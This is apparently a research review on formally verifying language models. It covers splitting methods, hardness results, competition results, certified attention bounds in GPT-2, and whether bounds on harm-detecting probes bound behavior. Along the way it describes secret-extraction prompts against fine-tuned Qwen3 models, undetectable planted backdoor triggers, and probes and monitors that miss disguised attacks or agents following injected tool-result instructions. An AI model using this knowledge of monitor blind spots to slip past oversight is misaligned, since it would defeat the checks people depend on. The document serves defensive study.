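GenBaB proved 73% to 90% of these cases, but almost all of the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs in the MLPs. This may be because the permitted changes were tiny. When the inputs to attention vary little, the error in its products is small even before any splitting. A free slot in a prompt lets an embedding vary much more, so attention would probably need more of the splits.

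The method also became less effective as network size increased in a test on three one-layer attention networks that classify handwritten digits. It certified 450 of the 463 images on which no attack had succeeded for the smallest network, 455 of 479 for the middle one, and only 232 of 482 for the largest. Extra cases don't always make up for a loose bound. On some small models, the exact softmax solver of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi outperformed a verifier that splits the problem into cases.

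### Splitting the tokens

Fixing which side each neuron is on can at best make a bound exact for the continuous region, so it doesn't close the gap between that region and the tokens. For the earlier network 1 − |x|, it would only confirm that the output reaches 1 between the two tokens.

For prompts, a more natural split divides the tokens allowed in a slot into groups and encloses each group in its own, smaller hull. No published verifier appears to do this for language models. The tool by Xu and colleagues comes closest, since it maximizes the final linear bound over the permitted words, but it computes that bound from a single region. The reasoning below is therefore not backed by experiments.

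In the last section's example, a slot allows the tokens (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the quantity is xy, which is 0 at every token but reaches 0.25 in the hull. Putting (0, 0) and (1, 0) in one group and (0, 1) in another closes the gap, because xy is 0 everywhere on the line between the first two. Grouping (1, 0) with (0, 1) would leave the bound at 0.25. The verifier should therefore group tokens by how the model behaves between them, since distance alone may be a poor guide.

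The cost depends on how much room the threshold leaves. With 20 such slots and the sum of xy as the quantity, the hulls give a bound of 5, and splitting a slot lowers it by 0.25. To prove a threshold of 2.5, the verifier has to split ten slots, which makes 1,024 cases. A threshold of 0.2 requires splitting all 20, which makes about a million. That is still far fewer than the 3.5 billion prompts in the set. (For a simple sum, a verifier could treat each slot separately and avoid the multiplication, but attention makes the slots depend on one another.)

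If the verifier keeps splitting until each group holds one token, every range shrinks to a point and the bound equals the model's actual output, apart from rounding. Token splitting is therefore complete for prompts. In the worst case, though, it computes bounds for all the larger groups and then tests every prompt individually, which takes more computation than enumerating the set.

If each slot's vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is divided into 100 groups of 1,000, a template with five free slots has 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, cases instead of 10²⁵ prompts. That is still the number of prompts in a template with two free slots, and each case needs more computation than a forward pass. Twenty slots would give 10⁴⁰ cases.

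The verifier doesn't have to split every slot in every case. Suppose it splits one slot at a time into 100 groups, and only some of the groups need further splitting at each step. Over five slots, the total number of cases is:

| Groups that need further splitting at each step | Total cases |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 10 in 100 | About 1.1 million |
| All | About 10¹⁰ |

The bounds are loosest during the first splits because the other slots still have their full hulls, so the verifier may be unable to rule out many groups at that stage.

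Splitting the vocabulary into groups of 1,000 tokens might also be barely better than using the whole vocabulary. As an extreme example, suppose each token has its own coordinate, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere, and the quantity to bound is the sum of the products of all pairs of coordinates. This sum is 0 at every token, but its maximum over the hull of k tokens is (1 − 1/k)/2. That is almost exactly 0.5 for the full vocabulary, 0.4995 for a group of 1,000 tokens, and 0.25 even for a group of two. Real embeddings have far fewer coordinates than there are tokens, and related tokens may lie close together. Grouping could therefore work better in practice, but only experiments on real models can show by how much.

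### What the hardness results rule out

Complexity theory explains why no one has found a splitting rule that always works quickly. Shi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that computing exact bounds for neural networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. A sound verifier can be fast if it sometimes answers "unknown", or complete if it is sometimes slow.

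Other work covers transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies how hard it is to decide whether any input makes a transformer give a chosen output. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a similar question for transformers that can restrict attention to earlier or later positions. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) considers templates and other stated sets of prompts. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a bad input exists.

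| Setting | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Idealized encoder, inputs of any length | Undecidable |
| The same, with length at most n | NP-complete relative to n, NEXPTIME-complete relative to the number of digits in n |
| Encoder with fixed-width numbers, any length | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed-precision hard-attention transformer, any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Idealized transformer with two attention layers, prompts from a template | NP-complete |

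"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs. Sälzer and colleagues proved undecidability by building transformers that accept a text only if it describes a valid solution to a tiling puzzle, a type of problem already known to be undecidable. The proof requires inputs of unlimited length and numbers whose precision grows with that length. It also uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, although Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a later result for softmax.

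This does not directly affect a threshold claim over a finite prompt set, because a computer can in principle test every prompt. Fixed-width numbers also make the encoder problem decidable even without a length limit. In the version with repeating position codes, any sufficiently long input contains a stretch that can be deleted without changing the output, so a search only needs to cover inputs up to a certain length. However, that length can be exponential in the size of the model, and NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

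Bergsträßer and colleagues obtained their EXPSPACE result by showing that a transformer of size N can count to about 2 raised to the power 2ᴺ. The shortest bad input can be about that long. For N = 10, that number is about 10³⁰⁸, so no user could send such a prompt. The NP-completeness results are more relevant to a model with a length limit.

The result for templates is the closest to the claims discussed here. Feng and Stiller found that one attention head reading the tokens directly is easy to verify. Its output has the form A/B, where A and B are sums with one term per position. Because B is positive, proving that c + A/B is at most 0 is the same as proving that cB + A is at most 0, and the verifier can maximize that sum by choosing the worst token for each slot separately. The method still works if earlier layers let each position see only a short window of tokens, but the computing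 time grows as the vocabulary size raised to a power proportional to the window's length, which soon becomes very long with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

With two heads, there are two denominators, and clearing them multiplies terms from different slots together. This makes exact certification co-NP-complete, which is as hard as proving that an instance of an NP-complete problem has no solution. With two attention layers that see the whole prompt, certification is co-NP-complete even with one head per layer and a reasonable margin between outputs. Chatbots have dozens of layers and many heads, so they fall far outside the easy class.

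Feng and Stiller also point out that a single prompt can disprove a false claim, and anyone can check it by running the model, but a true claim may have no comparably short proof. Unless NP = co-NP, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs can cover every true claim of this kind. Certification stays in co-NP if the only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities. Bounding whole sampled responses is harder because sampled tokens feed into later steps, so even checking one prompt exactly can require counting an enormous number of possible outcomes.

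These results all concern verifiers that can read the model's weights. A deterministic verifier that can only run the model has to test every prompt before it can certify the set, as Agarwal and colleagues describe.

Feng and Stiller measured how much an incomplete search can miss. They trained fictitious secrets into versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, along with refusals to reveal them. For each of 48 combinations of secret and model version, they tested all 4,096 prompts from a grammar with four parts and eight options for each part. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt extracted the secret. Testing 256 randomly selected prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of those 30 combinations. If only one prompt leaks, a tester has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

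Even the complete test's results depended on how the software ran the model. Processing prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time changed the leak result for 342 prompts and changed the verdict for one combination from safe to unsafe. A verifier that reads the weights doesn't need to test every prompt, but it can't always succeed quickly either. Theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant in a model a trigger that no efficient method can detect.

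### Does worst-case hardness apply to trained models?

The networks in these proofs are built to encode puzzles such as tiling problems, which chatbots are not trained to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their result relies on very large counters, so more restricted transformers may be easier to verify. Sälzer and colleagues say that their result does not rule out incomplete methods. Experiments with beta-CROWN and GenBaB also suggest that trained networks can be easier to verify than the ones in the proofs, since both methods settled most test cases on some trained networks after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Training a model to keep its bounds tight can make verification easier still.

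Splitting doesn't always help networks with ordinary training. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 100 neurons and smooth activation functions, the verifier certified 62 images both with and without splitting. An attack had failed on 92 images, so up to 30 more might have been certifiable. Shi and colleagues suggest that the bounds were too loose before splitting, possibly because the training had ignored robustness. Most language models are much deeper, and their developers don't train them to have tight bounds.

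The reply also faces a more specific objection for language models. Because they can follow instructions, the hard puzzle can be in the prompt instead of the weights. Feng and Stiller constructed one fixed transformer that reads a logical formula followed by a proposed solution, checks the solution step by step, and outputs a forbidden token if the solution is correct. The formula is the fixed part of the template, and the solution fills the free slots. Proving that the forbidden token never appears then amounts to proving that the formula has no solution, which is co-NP-complete.

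Their transformer is idealized, but a chatbot that can reliably check such formulas would create the same problem. Certifying the chatbot over every prompt up to some length would include certifying it on all these templates, and no complete verifier could be fast on all of them unless P = NP. A template for a customer's name and order number can't encode such a formula, so the objection doesn't apply to that prompt set.

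## How large a model can be verified today?

General-purpose verifiers can now prove claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the network's trained numbers). Researchers have also applied a verification method to GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, but they bounded only attention patterns in its second layer and estimated part of the bound from samples.

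### What the competition's tools can solve

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets of related problems, and a set qualified only if at least half of the entrants voted for it. The organizers ran the tools on rented servers of equal cost, and most entrants chose one with a single 24 GB graphics processor. The rules cap the total time for each set at six hours. The results therefore show what the tools can do on modest hardware, and someone with a larger budget could probably prove more.

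Alpha-beta-CROWN won, solving 94% of the problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92% and no penalties for wrong answers. A deliberately simple entry that runs an attack, then CROWN and alpha-CROWN, proved only 544 claims. Most of the winner's proofs therefore needed splitting or other refinements, although some sets of problems exaggerate the difference because they leave out cases that plain CROWN can prove.

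| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 |
| Image generators joined to a network that checks the image | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
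| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The lattice networks have up to 67 million weights, but many of these are zero, and a verifier can divide a two-dimensional input region into small pieces with little computation. The vision transformers are about a thousandth the size of the largest networks in the table, yet the winner solved only 61.5% of their problems, its lowest share in any of the 24 sets. These transformers have only two or three layers, and each pixel can change by only 1/255 of its range. Their designers also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is an affine step because it uses fixed averages after training.

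Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. This isn't good evidence that it outperformed the winner, because the designers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, so an incorrect answer of "proved" would rarely be detected. On two other sets, ACT lost points for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

In the text problems, which Casadio and colleagues contributed, the verifier analyzes a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes 30 numbers as input. It doesn't have to analyze a language model, because a separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector first. The two best tools settled every problem and found that 662 of the 1,080 claims were false. Each counterexample is a vector in a box around a sentence and its variations, so it may not correspond to any real sentence. None of the benchmarks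 that the organizers describe involves a model that generates text.

The competition also doesn't require certificates in the strict sense. A tool has to supply an input when it reports that a claim is false, but it can report a proof without providing a way to check it. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Even alpha-beta-CROWN was penalized for one answer, on a set of problems in which the designers had planted counterexamples that attacks usually miss.

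### Keeping the query-key product exact

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, a zonotope tool that placed sixth in the competition, to verify language models. Polynomial zonotopes can store the products of unknowns that come from multiplying a query by a key, which ordinary zonotopes can't. In 2025, Tobias Ladner, Ahmed Rayen Mhadhbi and Matthias Althoff extended polynomial zonotopes to transformers. They tested small classifiers with up to ten blocks and far fewer than a million parameters, and found the approach intractable for models the size of BERT.

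In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues use constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can also store equations that the unknowns must satisfy. Suppose a query is 1 + e and a key is 1 − e, for an unknown e between −1 and 1. Both lie in [0, 2], so intervals give an upper bound of 4 on their product, and the best blend of the two planes used in linear methods gives 2. A polynomial zonotope stores the product as 1 − e². Since e² lies between 0 and 1, this gives the exact upper bound of 1.

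Zhang and colleagues bound each term of a polynomial separately and add the results, so the bound can be loose even when the polynomial is stored exactly. For e − e², this gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Multiplying two 100-term expressions can produce 10,000 terms, so the method keeps only the largest and replaces the rest with independent errors, which is sound but loosens the bound further.

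The stored equations help with softmax and layer normalization. For softmax, one equation requires the attention weights to sum to 1. For layer normalization, the method uses the fact that the d normalized coordinates have a mean of zero and their squares sum to at most d. If one coordinate equals z, the others must sum to −z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(d − 1). Therefore z can't exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is about 28 for GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates. This limit holds however loose the earlier bounds are, so the division in layer normalization can't make the bounds grow without limit.

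On a two-layer toy model with an input radius of 0.1, the output bounds were 4,481 wide with neither the attention-weight constraint nor the limit on layer normalization, and 7.6 wide with both. Plain intervals gave bounds 76.6 wide. Most of the improvement at this radius came from the limit on layer normalization. At a radius of 0.01, the attention-weight constraint mattered more.

### Three questions about an attention head

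Zhang and colleagues use these bounds to check three properties of a head when every coordinate of every token's embedding can change slightly:

- **Top-token stability:** the token with the largest attention weight stays the same.
- **Evidence mass:** the total weight on a chosen set of tokens stays above a threshold, typically 0.2 for one token.
- **Entropy:** a measure of how widely attention is spread stays within computed limits.

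The top-token test can skip the softmax because softmax never changes the order of the scores. The verifier only has to show that every other token's score minus the top token's score is negative. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, these differences are exactly quadratic in the embeddings, but GPT-2 applies layer normalization before attention, which adds an approximation error even in the first layer.

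Zhang and colleagues used 60 sentences with a repeated name to test two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified as attending to a previous copy of the same word. With the embeddings unchanged, one head attended most to the expected token in all 60 sentences and the other in 36. For embedding changes within a radius of 0.0005, they certified this behavior in all 60 sentences for the first head but in only one for the second. They could therefore certify both heads together for only one sentence.

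### Replacing several layers with one linear map

Passing polynomial zonotopes through a model layer by layer works badly because each layer adds errors that the next attention step multiplies together. On a four-layer toy model, at a radius of 0.005, this procedure certified the top token in 12.5% of cases at the third layer and in none at the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues instead treat all the layers before the one they want to check as a single function f. At the original input x₀, they compute its Jacobian J, a table of how quickly each output changes with each input. For a small change δ, they write

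f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + remainder.

Each column of J becomes one term with its own unknown, and the same unknown appears at every token position. Errors that affect a query and several keys in the same way can then cancel. To limit the computation, the method keeps only the largest columns (128 of 6,144 for GPT-2 small) and adds the rest to the remainder. The number of terms no longer grows with depth. On the toy model, certified rates rose to 95% at the third layer and 85% at the fourth.

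The next table gives the top-token results for three pretrained models. The attack-based ceiling is the share of cases in which neither random sampling nor a targeted attack found a change in the top token. A sound method can't certify more than that share, although the share in which the top token never changes may be lower.

| Model | Parameters | Attention layer | Radius | Certified | Attack-based ceiling |
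|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | First | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Second | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% |

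The samples were small. The GPT-2 small percentages for the first two layers come from five texts, those for GPT-2 medium from three, and the third-layer percentage from one, although each percentage counts every head and token position separately. Each text took about 2,700 seconds on GPT-2 medium. For the second layer of GPT-2 small, the paper gives a time of about 22 seconds but also a breakdown that adds up to about 220, so the larger model took between 12 and 120 times as long.

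Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to the outputs of complete models. For GPT-2 small, they checked whether the most likely next token remained the most likely when the embeddings changed. This is a threshold claim, since every other token's logit minus the top token's must stay below zero. At a radius of 0.002, the method succeeded on 90% of 50 texts when it compared only the 20 leading candidates, which matches the attack-based ceiling. When it compared the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it succeeded on 40%.

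Most of that drop comes from a shortcut. Differentiating every logit separately would take too long, so for the other 50,237 tokens the method estimates how far the model's final vector can move and multiplies that distance by the length of each token's output vector. This assumes the final vector moves in the worst direction for every token at once. The shortcut lowered the rate much less at smaller radii, where the full-vocabulary rate was 92% at 0.001 and 98% at 0.0005.

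### Is a bound with a sampled error a proof?

A rigorous version of the linear map needs an upper limit on the remainder, which depends on how much the Jacobian can vary within the region. Zhang and colleagues could not compute a tight limit, so they sampled 30 points and enlarged the largest variation they found by a safety factor. The full-vocabulary test similarly uses 20 points to estimate how far the final vector can move, then doubles the estimate.

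The largest value in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum, for the same reason that a failed attack can't establish a worst case. Thirty points are also very few in a region with 6,144 dimensions. The safety factor may cover the difference, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that it does. The results for deeper layers and complete models therefore show only that the claim holds if the true error is no larger than the estimate. They aren't statistical certificates either, because the procedure gives no confidence level for that condition.

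This has already caused errors. With a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified two GPT-2 cases that an attack then broke. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, which lowered the full-vocabulary rate at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%. With the new factor, attacks broke none of the certified outputs across 450 combinations of text and radius. This is useful evidence that the estimates are usually large enough, but the combinations came from only 150 texts, and the researchers chose the new factor after seeing the earlier failures.

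The paper argues that soundness holds because a rigorous limit on the remainder also exists and is always larger than the sampled estimate. But that doesn't show that the true error is smaller than the estimate. A proof would have to use the rigorous limit, which is far too loose. For the fourth layer of the toy model at radius 0.01, the rigorous limit is about 249, while the sampled estimate is 0.22. Layer normalization already keeps the coordinates within about 2.6 before scaling, so a limit of 249 doesn't usefully constrain them.

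The first-layer results don't use a sampled remainder. Those for the top token are the strongest in the study, and on a tiny model they agreed with a check of all 256 corners of the region in each of 24 cases. The evidence-mass results are harder to accept. In GPT-2 small's first layer at radius 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of cases, although the attack left the property intact in only 44.8%. If both figures describe the same claims, the certificates must be false in about 195 of the 480 cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the attack disrupting evidence mass in cases their method certifies, which would make those certificates wrong. The two figures might instead measure slightly different properties, but until someone resolves the conflict, the evidence-mass certificates shouldn't count as proofs.

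### What makes larger models harder

Region size strongly affects how many claims can be certified. Doubling the radius for GPT-2 medium cut the certified rate from 41.1% to 13.5%, while the attack-based ceiling fell only from 90.9% to 83.1%, so most of the claims that lost certificates were probably still true. A bigger region can also make claims false. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, increasing the radius from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered the ceiling from 72.7% to 24.6%. For BERT-tiny, a ball of radius 0.002 contains no prompt except the original, so even these very small regions can be too large for the method.

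The certified rate also seems to depend on width, the number of coordinates in each token's vector. At the same layer and radius, it was 47.9% for GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates, and 13.5% for GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the method keeping a smaller fraction of the Jacobian's columns in wider models. They haven't tested this explanation on GPT-2. On BERT-tiny, the certified rate fell from 96.7% to 90.0% when they kept 32 times as many columns.

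Width also changed which of the older methods worked better. In the second layer of GPT-2 small, plain intervals certified 26.9% of cases and CROWN only 0.2%. CROWN bounds the product of each query coordinate and key coordinate separately, while the interval method in this study first combines the products into one formula for the whole score. If one pair contributes ef and another −ef, the two terms cancel exactly in the combined formula, but CROWN's bound includes the error from both. Each GPT-2 small head adds 64 such products. This can't fully explain the difference, because BERT-tiny's heads also have 64 coordinates and CROWN did much better than intervals there.

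In competition data on image classifiers, the effect of network width on verification difficulty also seems to depend on the size of the input region. With pixel changes of up to 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of properties for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. At 8/255, both rates were about 1.3%.

In GPT-2 small, the gap between certified results and the attack-based ceiling grew from 2.5 percentage points in the first layer to 30 in the second and 35 in the third. The single linear map keeps the number of terms constant, but its error can grow as it covers more layers. On the toy model, at a radius of 0.005, the sampled error estimate rose from 0.005 for one preceding layer to 0.06 for three.

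The attention results in the table cover only eight-token inputs. The Jacobian has one column for each coordinate of each token, so in GPT-2 small it would grow from 6,144 columns to 76,800 for a 100-token prompt. The number of position pairs in attention would grow even faster, from 64 to 10,000, counting the pairs that causal masking removes. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's synthetic tests, the certified rate fell to zero by 32 tokens.

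Limited software support is another obstacle. To run alpha-CROWN on BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite the softmax and replace the activation function with a similar one. The altered model classified 90% of their test sentences correctly, compared with 100% for the original. A proof about the altered model wouldn't apply to the original.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct method can certify a false claim if the computer rounds a bound in the wrong direction. Suppose the true upper bound is 0.504 and the threshold is 0.5. A program that rounds to the nearest two decimal places stores 0.50 and accepts the claim. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down prevents this error, because the stored interval then always contains the true one. Here the program would store 0.51 and report "unknown". The developers of PyRAT, which placed third in the competition, say that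 it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for its faster mode on graphics processors.

Even if the verifier rounds carefully, its bound may not hold for the deployed model, which also rounds and whose results can depend on the order of operations. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Language models often use 16-bit formats, which are less precise. In bfloat16, a common one, neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart.

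The competition deals with this by checking counterexamples with one fixed software version. If a counterexample's input is valid but its output misses the constraints by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the organizers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference output is also rounded.

A verifier for a language model could treat each rounding step as a small extra error and propagate it with the others. If the resulting bound stayed below the threshold, the claim would hold for every order of operations that the error limits cover. Without this calculation, a very small margin offers little assurance, because just processing prompts in groups changed some of Feng and Stiller's results.

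### The distance to current language models

The two open models that Feng and Stiller tested have about 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, roughly 23 and 90 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion, or 2,800 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Researchers have obtained guarantees for models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, but with methods that don't propagate bounds through the weights.

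GPT-2 medium may not be the largest language model anyone has analyzed through its weights. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a method that Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen introduced in September 2026 for verifying large GPT models. But researchers are still working on much smaller transformers, and Liu and colleagues, whose experiments went up to TinyBERT, say the field is at a very early stage.

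We can't predict a certified rate for an 8-billion-parameter model from the GPT-2 results, which cover two model sizes and a handful of texts. Current models also differ from GPT-2 in architecture and training. Even verifying a model that large would not be enough, because a useful prompt set needs regions that contain many prompts, and every region in the table surrounds a single eight-token text.

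## Would a bound on an internal feature be a bound on behavior?

Bounding an internal feature is easier than bounding what a model writes. If the feature is at layer k, the verifier can skip every later layer, where bounds are usually loosest. Most features are linear or nearly linear functions of the activations (the vectors inside the model), so they suit the standard methods. A feature's value for a given prompt involves no random sampling, and it expresses "harm" as a number.

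Suppose a verifier proves that a harm feature stays at or below t for every prompt in S. To conclude that the model behaves safely on S, we also need to know that a low value rules out harmful behavior and that t is the right boundary between low and high.

### Writing the claim

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe averages the residual-stream vectors at one layer over the prompt's last eight tokens, rescales the coordinates to get a vector x, and computes a score. The threshold claim is

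*for every prompt p in S, w · x(p) + b is at most t.*

Averaging and rescaling are affine, so a verifier can fold them into the weights. Some probes convert the score z into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Because the sigmoid always increases, capping the probability at 10% is the same as capping z at t = ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write its encoder as

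z = φ(Wh + b),

where h is the activation vector and each coordinate of z is one feature. If φ is ReLU, feature j equals ReLU(wⱼ · h + bⱼ), where wⱼ is row j of W. For any t from 0 up, the feature stays at or below t exactly when wⱼ · h + bⱼ does, so the ReLU adds no relaxation error.

Another common choice of φ, called TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The same linear bound still proves the claim, but it may be stricter than necessary, because a feature with a high value still becomes zero if enough other features are higher. To use this fact, the verifier would have to compare the feature with thousands of others.

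### How many layers are left to bound?

A verifier that stopped at the feature's layer would still have to cover most of the model's layers. Tsatsos chose layers by how well they separated safe from unsafe prompts, typically the 19th of 28 layers in the smallest model, the 18th of 32 in the next, and the 41st of 48 and 44th of 64 in the two largest. Stopping there would skip between 15% and 44% of the layers. The certified attention results for GPT-2 small went no deeper than the third layer, and each covered a region around a single short text.

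A bound on the prompt's activations also doesn't cover the activations produced while the model writes its response. To cover them, S must be expanded to include partial responses, as it is for bounds on whole responses.

### Does a low value rule out harmful behavior?

A probe's score depends on one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. As Tsatsos points out, moving the activations in any perpendicular direction leaves the score unchanged, but later layers can use all of those directions.

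For example, suppose the later layers compute a harm score h₁ + h₂, and the probe measures only h₁. If h₂ is close to zero throughout the training data, the probe predicts harm almost perfectly there. Even if a verifier proves that h₁ never exceeds 0.1 on S, S could still contain a prompt with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 5, which has a harm score of 5.

To rule out such cases by proof, the verifier would have to show that the later layers produce no harmful output from any activation vector with a low probe score. This requires analyzing all the layers that the bound on the feature was meant to let it skip, over a region that is limited in only one direction. A proof built from a mechanistic explanation of those layers might be easier. Without a proof, only tests support the link between the feature and behavior, so the conclusion about behavior is no stronger than those tests, even if the bound on the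 feature is rigorous.

Probes do well on tests that resemble their training data and much worse on others. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes detected malicious prompts with over 98% accuracy on familiar datasets, but that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. Tsatsos measured AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. It was 0.88 to 0.93 on the collection that supplied the training prompts and 0.67 to 0.84 on another. On the second collection, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, which suggests that they respond partly to alarming language.

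*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 14% of short attack requests, 63% of those that developed over several turns, and 99% of those inside very long prompts. It missed so many in long prompts because the other tokens outweigh the few that score high. If 100 tokens score 10 each and 900,000 others score −1 each, the average is still about −1. A verifier might easily prove a low upper bound on the probe's score for such prompts, but this would not bound the model's behavior, because the model may still answer the request.

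The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed only 3% of the requests inside long prompts, but 42% of requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. An automated check had confirmed that the responses to these disguised requests were harmful. Google DeepMind has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, where they catch many attacks using little compute. A worst-case bound is supposed to cover attackers who adapt to the defense, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce those attackers' success.

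Better probe training may narrow the gap. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that probes generalized better across ten datasets when they used directions derived from harmful and harmless personas. Tsatsos also found that probes kept working on later versions of the same models, even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But further training of the model can break a probe. In one experiment from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful completions as training continued, although harmful and harmless completions remained separable. Developers would have to retest the link after every update and recompute the bound for the new weights.

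Sparse autoencoder features can also change when the autoencoder is retrained. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. At best, about 64% of features reappeared, and in one setting almost none did. A model may therefore have no single "harm feature" to bound. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the unstable features as a group span subspaces that recur between training runs. A bound on the activations' whole component in such a subspace might therefore be more stable than a bound on one feature.

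Li and colleagues found that changing a single token could often switch chosen features on or off without much effect on the model's own activations. If an attacker switched off a harm feature this way, the model would probably behave much as before.

Steering experiments, which add a feature's direction to the activations, give stronger evidence that some features affect behavior. They show that a high value can cause the behavior, but a bound is useful only if the behavior can't happen without one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) also prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce, so its effects may not carry over to prompts.

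### Choosing the threshold

If t is too high, the claim is easy to prove but allows harmful behavior. If t is too low, ordinary prompts exceed it and the claim is false. A value that works for one dataset may also fail on another. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in the other.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that predict whether a software agent will follow hidden instructions in a tool result it has just received. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the result as provisional.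 Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19% and 20% at thresholds intended to allow 10%.

Gao also works out how many examples a threshold needs. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent safe cases. More than 5% of safe cases can exceed it only if all m examples came from the lowest-scoring 95%, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability falls below 5% once m reaches 59. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to establish even a 10% limit with 95% confidence.

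For a bound on a harm feature, the dangerous errors are harmful cases with low scores. If the threshold t is set just below the lowest score among 59 independent harmful cases, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of harmful cases from that source score below t. Reducing that share to one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million cases. Even then, the guarantee would not cover an attacker's prompts.

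### Letting the feature control the output

A bound on an internal feature is also a bound on behavior if software blocks every prompt whose probe score for that feature exceeds a threshold τ. The proof then has to show that the score stays above τ for every harmful prompt in S. For example, if S consists of one harmful request followed by any 20 tokens, a proof would guarantee that the system blocks the request whatever the suffix, regardless of how the model would have responded. Someone still has to decide which prompts count as harmful, and the verifier still has to bound every layer up to the probe.

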